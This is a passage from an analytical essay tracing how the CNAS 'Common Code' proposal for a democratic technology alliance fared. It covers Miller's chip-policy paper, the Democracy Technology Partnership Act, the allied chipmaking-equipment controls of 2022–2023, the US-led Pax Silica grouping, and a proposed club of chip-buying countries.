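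The main change was in how the reports treated disputes among allies. *Common Code* left data privacy and the regulation of online platforms for later. Nietsche and her colleagues wanted the United States and Europe to manage their disputes over privacy, competition law, digital sovereignty and China first, to prepare for cooperation. This was a sensible response to European doubts about American leadership, although such disputes can last for decades. Unlike the Quad, the Atlantic partnership included the Netherlands but not Japan, whose companies could still supply many of the machines used to make chips.

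### Chips again, in "Rewire"

The fullest treatment of chips was *Rewire* (Miller 2022), a paper on American chip policy for a separate CNAS project on industrial policy. Chris Miller is a historian at Tufts University's Fletcher School who also wrote *Chip War*. Rasser commented on his draft, and the two agreed that the United States should control chipmaking equipment together with its allies. Miller was more specific about which equipment to control and more doubtful about public money for fabs.

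He thought it unrealistic to control equipment for making logic chips, the kind that process data, above 14 nanometres. The number labels a generation of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. China could buy equipment for the older generations from other suppliers, so a ban would fail. He wanted strict limits on equipment for the newer generations, and he wanted them to stay in place even as the technology advanced. He also wanted the allies to map the important components inside the machines and consider controlling those too, since a country that cannot buy a machine may try to build one from imported parts.

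Miller also raised a problem that *Common Code* omits. He called a technology that rivals cannot easily replace a "choke point", and said that every use of one gives the rival more reason to develop a substitute. In the earlier example, a joint ban by A and B cuts China off this year, but it also guarantees a new Chinese company ten orders a year if it can learn to make the machine. A choke point lasts longest if it is never used, but then it brings no benefit. Miller had no complete answer. Acting with allies makes substitutes harder to find, and spending on research may keep the technology ahead of imitations.

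The purpose of the controls had also changed. Rasser and colleagues wanted to maintain the democracies' lead. Miller thought the older policy of keeping rivals two generations behind was no longer enough. He argued that the United States now had to widen the gap, and he listed slowing China's technological advances among the four aims of policy. An ally that had agreed to help maintain the lead might well have refused to help widen it.

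Miller agreed that too much chip production was concentrated in East Asia, but his evidence undermines part of the argument in *Common Code*, which relied heavily on the pandemic to show how fragile supply chains were. Chipmakers shipped nearly 8 per cent more chips in 2020 and 20 per cent more in 2021. Miller blamed the shortage mostly on carmakers, who had cancelled their orders and then found that demand recovered quickly. The industry had also come through an earthquake in Taiwan and a tsunami in Japan with only minor disruption. He saw the danger as war or political pressure around Taiwan. If he was right, a new fab in Japan or South Korea, both proposed members of the technology alliance, would offer little protection against a wider war in the region.

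Miller wanted the American government to press TSMC and Samsung, the South Korean chipmaker, to build more of their advanced fabs abroad and to introduce each new generation of chips in the United States at the same time as at home. He did not propose a consortium. He accepted that some subsidy was necessary because building in America costs more, but his history of the industry made him wary of it. Cheap loans helped Japanese firms win the market for memory chips in the 1980s, but the firms ended up with too many factories and too little profit. European governments repeatedly backed companies that failed, while ASML grew by selling to customers around the world with little help from the state. A fab consortium of ten governments, each wanting a share of the factories, could easily repeat these mistakes.

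Miller discussed AI mainly as a growing market for chips, with Nvidia as the leading example. He doubted that controls on chips themselves would affect China much, because most types were easy to buy second-hand. Less than three weeks after CNAS published his report, the American government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

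## What governments did afterwards

No government set up the technology alliance. Jain and Kroenig were still arguing for one in *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022), nearly two years after *Common Code*. But governments adopted some of the policies the alliance was meant to coordinate, and eight American senators tried to write much of the plan into law. Their bill is the best evidence that the project influenced anyone in power.

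### The Senate bill

Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Democracy Technology Partnership Act* (2021), or S. 604, on 4 March with three other Democrats and four Republicans. The bill would have created an office in the State Department, headed by an ambassador, to build a partnership of democracies. The partners would coordinate technical standards, export controls, investment screening and supply chains. The bill would also have authorised a $5 billion fund for joint research and for technology investments in other countries, though Congress would have had to approve the money separately.

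Parts of the bill closely follow the executive summary that Rasser and colleagues had published in October 2020:

| *Common Code* | S. 604 |
|---|---|
| "economic power rooted in technological advances" | "economic competition rooted in technological advances" |
| "will garner economic, military, and political strength for decades" | the same words |
| "integrity and efficacy of postwar institutions are increasingly challenged" | "integrity and efficacy of post-World War II international institutions are increasingly challenged" |
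| "growing investments in and deployments of emerging technologies" | the same words, with two commas added |
| "a new multilateral architecture for technology policy" | "a new multilateral diplomatic architecture for technology policy" |

So many matches, in nearly the same order, cannot be a coincidence. The wording most likely came from CNAS, which had published it more than four months before the bill, though CNAS and the Senate may both have borrowed from something older. Senate staff may have used a CNAS text other than *Common Code*, since the project's undated web page, *Technology Alliance*, also has the phrase about strength for decades.

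The senators also rewrote one sentence to give a different reason for new approaches. Rasser and colleagues wanted them so that "the future of technology is a beneficial one". In the bill, they are needed so that the United States "continues to lead in critical technologies". A European official who already suspected that the alliance was a way to preserve American dominance would have found support for that in the bill.

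The bill's membership criteria also resembled those in *Common Code*. Partners had to be democracies with advanced technology sectors and a record of, or interest in, cooperating with the United States on defence and intelligence. The bill allowed "political and economic unions" to join, which would have let in the EU, and it included a research consortium for chipmaking. But it named no countries and set no voting rule, and an American office would have run the effort instead of a shared secretariat. It also gave money and priority to joint research and data privacy, which *Common Code* had left for later.

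On 30 March, ten former officials and think tank leaders wrote to the secretary of state and the national security adviser in support of the bill. The signatories, listed in *Bipartisan National Security Leaders Agree* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2021), included Ash Carter, a former defence secretary, and two former intelligence chiefs. Richard Fontaine signed as chief executive of CNAS, and another signatory, Michèle Flournoy, had co-founded it. The letter is therefore weak evidence that the bill had support beyond people close to CNAS.

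The bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and never became law on its own. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the State Department $500 million over five years to work with allies on chips and secure telecommunications, but that part of the law grew out of a chip bill that Warner and the Republican John Cornyn had introduced in June 2020, four months before *Common Code* appeared. In January 2023 the State Department opened an office for critical and emerging technology under a special envoy. It resembled the office proposed in S. 604 but had no $5 billion fund and no partnership of democracies to run.

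Marco Rubio, another of the bill's sponsors, said in *Bipartisan Senators Introduce Legislation to Reassert Democratic Leadership in Technology Strategy* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2021) that he hoped the bill would push the administration to lead. He became secretary of state in January 2025, and that December his department launched its own technology grouping, with different membership rules.

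### People who moved into government

Rasser and colleagues thanked seven people for comments on their draft, and two of them soon joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, who had founded a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, went to the White House in March 2021 to work on technology and national security. Ely Ratner of CNAS became assistant secretary of defence for the Indo-Pacific. Kurt Campbell, who had founded CNAS with Flournoy, also joined the administration as White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific and helped to arrange the first summit of the Quad's leaders.

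These careers show that the project's ideas had a way into government, but they are poor evidence that officials acted on them. Ratner's job was mainly military. Matheny left the White House in the summer of 2022, before the main chip controls, and researchers at his Georgetown centre had published their own proposals for controlling chipmaking equipment. Campbell had publicly favoured a different approach from the project's. In January 2021 he and Rush Doshi, who also joined the White House, argued in Foreign Affairs for ad hoc groups, each dealing with one problem, rather than a grand coalition for everything.

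Officials could also have found similar ideas elsewhere. Rasser and colleagues acknowledged, citing work from 2019, that former American officials had already called for a "Tech 10". In March 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their controls on advanced chipmaking machines. Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had paid for the Technology Alliance Project, and Matheny sat on the commission. This makes it very hard to separate CNAS's influence from that of the people around it.

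### What governments built instead

The governments divided the alliance's proposed work among several smaller or looser arrangements:

| Proposal in *Common Code* | Nearest government action | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A standing group of ten democracies and the EU | Quad working group and EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021); Pax Silica (2025) | The first two had fewer members, and the third is open to non-democracies |
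| Joint controls on chipmaking equipment | American rules (October 2022), then Japanese and Dutch rules (July and September 2023) | Three sets of national rules, agreed in private |
| A shared fab consortium | National subsidies, including the CHIPS and Science Act | Governments competed for factories |
| Common norms for surveillance technology | Quad technology principles (September 2021) | Broad principles with no list of forbidden uses |

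The Quad's leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technology on 12 March 2021, eight days after Warner introduced his bill. It dealt with technical standards, telecommunications suppliers, biotechnology and supply chains. Rasser had urged the Quad to take up much of this agenda two months earlier in *Networked*. The report was written for Australia's foreign ministry, so some of the officials preparing the summit may well have read it. But the four governments had their own reasons to work on these subjects, and the timing alone doesn't show that they needed his advice.

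The Trade and Technology Council was closer in scope to the proposed alliance. The European Commission proposed the council in December 2020, six weeks after CNAS published *Common Code*. Its only members were the United States and the EU, which was an equal partner in the council but would have had no vote in the alliance. The council began in June 2021 with ten working groups, including ones on export controls, investment screening, standards and supply chains.

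Both bodies depended on the leaders who had set them up. The council's ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024. After the change of president in Washington, the two sides dealt with each other mainly through a trade agreement, set out in a joint statement in August 2025. India was due to host a Quad leaders' summit in 2025, but the summit did not take place that year. By November 2026 all four Quad countries were working together on AI supply chains, but they did so within Pax Silica, a larger group that the State Department had launched.

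### How the equipment controls came about

The project's most successful prediction was of controls on chipmaking equipment, though Rasser and colleagues had planned for the countries to agree on them first, which did not happen. The first important allied restriction predated the project. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to send its most advanced machine to China lapse.

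On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. For a time, American equipment makers gave up sales while their Japanese and Dutch competitors were free to continue, as in the earlier example of country A. Miller had recommended limits at about the same level of technology in *Rewire*, but the paper almost certainly came out too late to shape such complex rules, though officials may already have known his views.

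Washington then bargained with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments that mattered most. The three reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan's export controls, which covered 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch controls followed on 1 September. Chinese fabs bought what they could before the controls began. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales.

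The three sets of rules also did not meet the common standard Rasser and colleagues wanted, partly because the governments have different legal powers. American law can apply to some foreign-made machines that contain American parts or technology, and the 2022 rules restrict American citizens from helping advanced Chinese fabs. The Japanese and Dutch rules mainly list particular goods that need an export licence, and neither names China. The EU's common control list normally follows agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block a decision, so the Dutch government used a national power that EU law allows.

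These legal differences gave the United States leverage. In October 2023 it used the wider reach of its export law to restrict some older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover. The Netherlands could not veto this restriction, although it could have blocked a joint control in the technology alliance. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those machines under its own licensing.

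American and allied controls do seem to have slowed China in the most advanced chips. Kilcrease and Gertz (2026) write in *Public Comments Submitted in Response to USTR Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* that the controls have constrained China's expansion there, but that Chinese firms have turned to older kinds of chips, in which China accounts for more than half of the world's planned growth in capacity. *Common Code* included no plan for this shift. Controls that keep a rival out of one part of an industry can push its money into another part, where the democracies may end up depending on that rival.

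The history supports two quite different conclusions about the need for an alliance. The first is that a small deal was enough. Three countries made most of the machines, and all three had rules in force within eleven months of the first American ones. The leaders of an alliance might not have held their first meeting in that time. Including Italy or Canada would have added little and given one more country a veto.

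Second, the deal worked only as long as each government chose to keep to it. It had no public text, no agreed way to extend it to more machines and no compensation for lost sales. Rasser still wanted an alliance after the deal, and later American policy gave his argument some support. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. Allies that had given up equipment sales at Washington's request had no vote on the decision.

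The first conclusion is stronger for the 2023 equipment controls, because the deal did produce them. The second is a fair warning about how long such deals last. But the alliance proposed in *Common Code* could not have stopped the United States from changing its mind under Trump either, because Rasser and colleagues had decided against a treaty or other binding commitments.

### Pax Silica

Four days after Trump's announcement about the H200, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led group to secure AI supply chains. It covers chips, minerals, energy and data infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) names seven founding signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the launch as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash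 AI potential*. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

In size and subject, this is the closest governments have come to building a technology alliance. American officials called it a "coalition of capabilities", BTW Media reported in January 2026, and chose members for their industrial and technological strengths. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were about to join, though both are ruled by monarchs and neither would have met the democratic test in *Common Code* or S. 604.

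Pax Silica brings in countries with money and energy that few democracies can match, but it gives up the shared commitment to the rule of law that led Rasser to expect members to trust one another. Even the democracies have looked for reassurance, with the EU seeking protection from the United States, its main partner, as well as from China. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions.

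The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, and Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined the same month, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the decision as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reported that France had called the pact "colonisation" and that, only a fortnight before the signing, Brussels had announced plans to depend less on foreign suppliers. Critics of the CNAS plan had raised the same European doubts six years earlier. The EU joined despite them, on the understanding that the declaration was not legally binding.

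Members' obligations remain vague. At a briefing in December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, mentioned information sharing but few other obligations, and he did not directly answer a question about cutting exports to China. One analyst quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, published before the Netherlands joined, thought the group was largely symbolic and said any investments would take at least five years to produce results. Dutch membership makes the group more useful for equipment controls in principle, but the declaration does not require members to adopt them.

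On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further statement, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only five of these countries were among the technology alliance's ten proposed members, and none is in the EU. The Netherlands, the most important foreign maker of advanced chipmaking machines, did not sign. The declaration does not mention China by name, but it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology.

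The ten governments proposed five working groups:

- innovation policy;
- the adoption of advanced AI;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure industrial hubs;
- technology security and resilience.

*Common Code* had planned similar groups, but under regular meetings of ministers and senior officials.

Funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, one-twentieth of what the senators had proposed in 2021. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had provided or the department had spent. Under a separate plan, up to $50 million would go to a system for checking sensitive cargo, beginning in Panama, though the public notice listed total funding as zero.

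Open membership has already caused a dispute over whether members can also join rival groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and also signed the agreement founding a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, to 35 countries that had signed a related American statement on AI. The letter warns that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with joining competing initiatives. A group that selects members for their capabilities will attract governments that want to trade with both the United States and China, and Washington will have to decide how much exclusivity it can demand.

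### A club for chip buyers

In comments to the US Trade Representative in 2026, CNAS researchers Emily Kilcrease, a co-author of *Lighting the Path*, and Geoffrey Gertz proposed a "chips club" that would be narrower and stricter than the technology alliance. It would cover mature chips, mainly logic chips made at 28 nanometres or above, which are used in products such as cars and household appliances. *Common Code* had concentrated on countries that sell machines to China, whereas Kilcrease and Gertz want countries that buy chips to use their combined market to support suppliers outside China.

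Members would keep Chinese chips out of government purchases and be able to block them from critical infrastructure. They would also charge a common tariff on Chinese chips and none on one another's. The United States already has a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese semiconductors, but it has little effect because most of the chips arrive inside other goods. The club would therefore tax the chips within a product. At a 50 per cent rate, an imported washing machine with $10 of Chinese chips would incur a $5 charge.

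The commitments would be binding. If a member subsidised a fab without telling the others, they could put duties on its chips. *Common Code* had no such means of enforcement. Members' chipmakers would also gain customers, whereas the equipment controls had cost companies sales. Manufacturers and consumers who now buy cheaper Chinese chips would pay more, so governments would have to defend the higher prices at home.

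Kilcrease and Gertz do not require members to be democracies. They consider Europe essential because the EU accounts for about 20 per cent of the world's final consumption of semiconductors and the United States for another 25 per cent. Direct government purchases make up only about 1 per cent of the chip market, so the proposal also needs the tariff. But Europe is working on rules that favour its own suppliers, partly to reduce its dependence on the United States. To join the club, it would have to open its public contracts to American chipmakers and agree part of its tariff policy with the other members.
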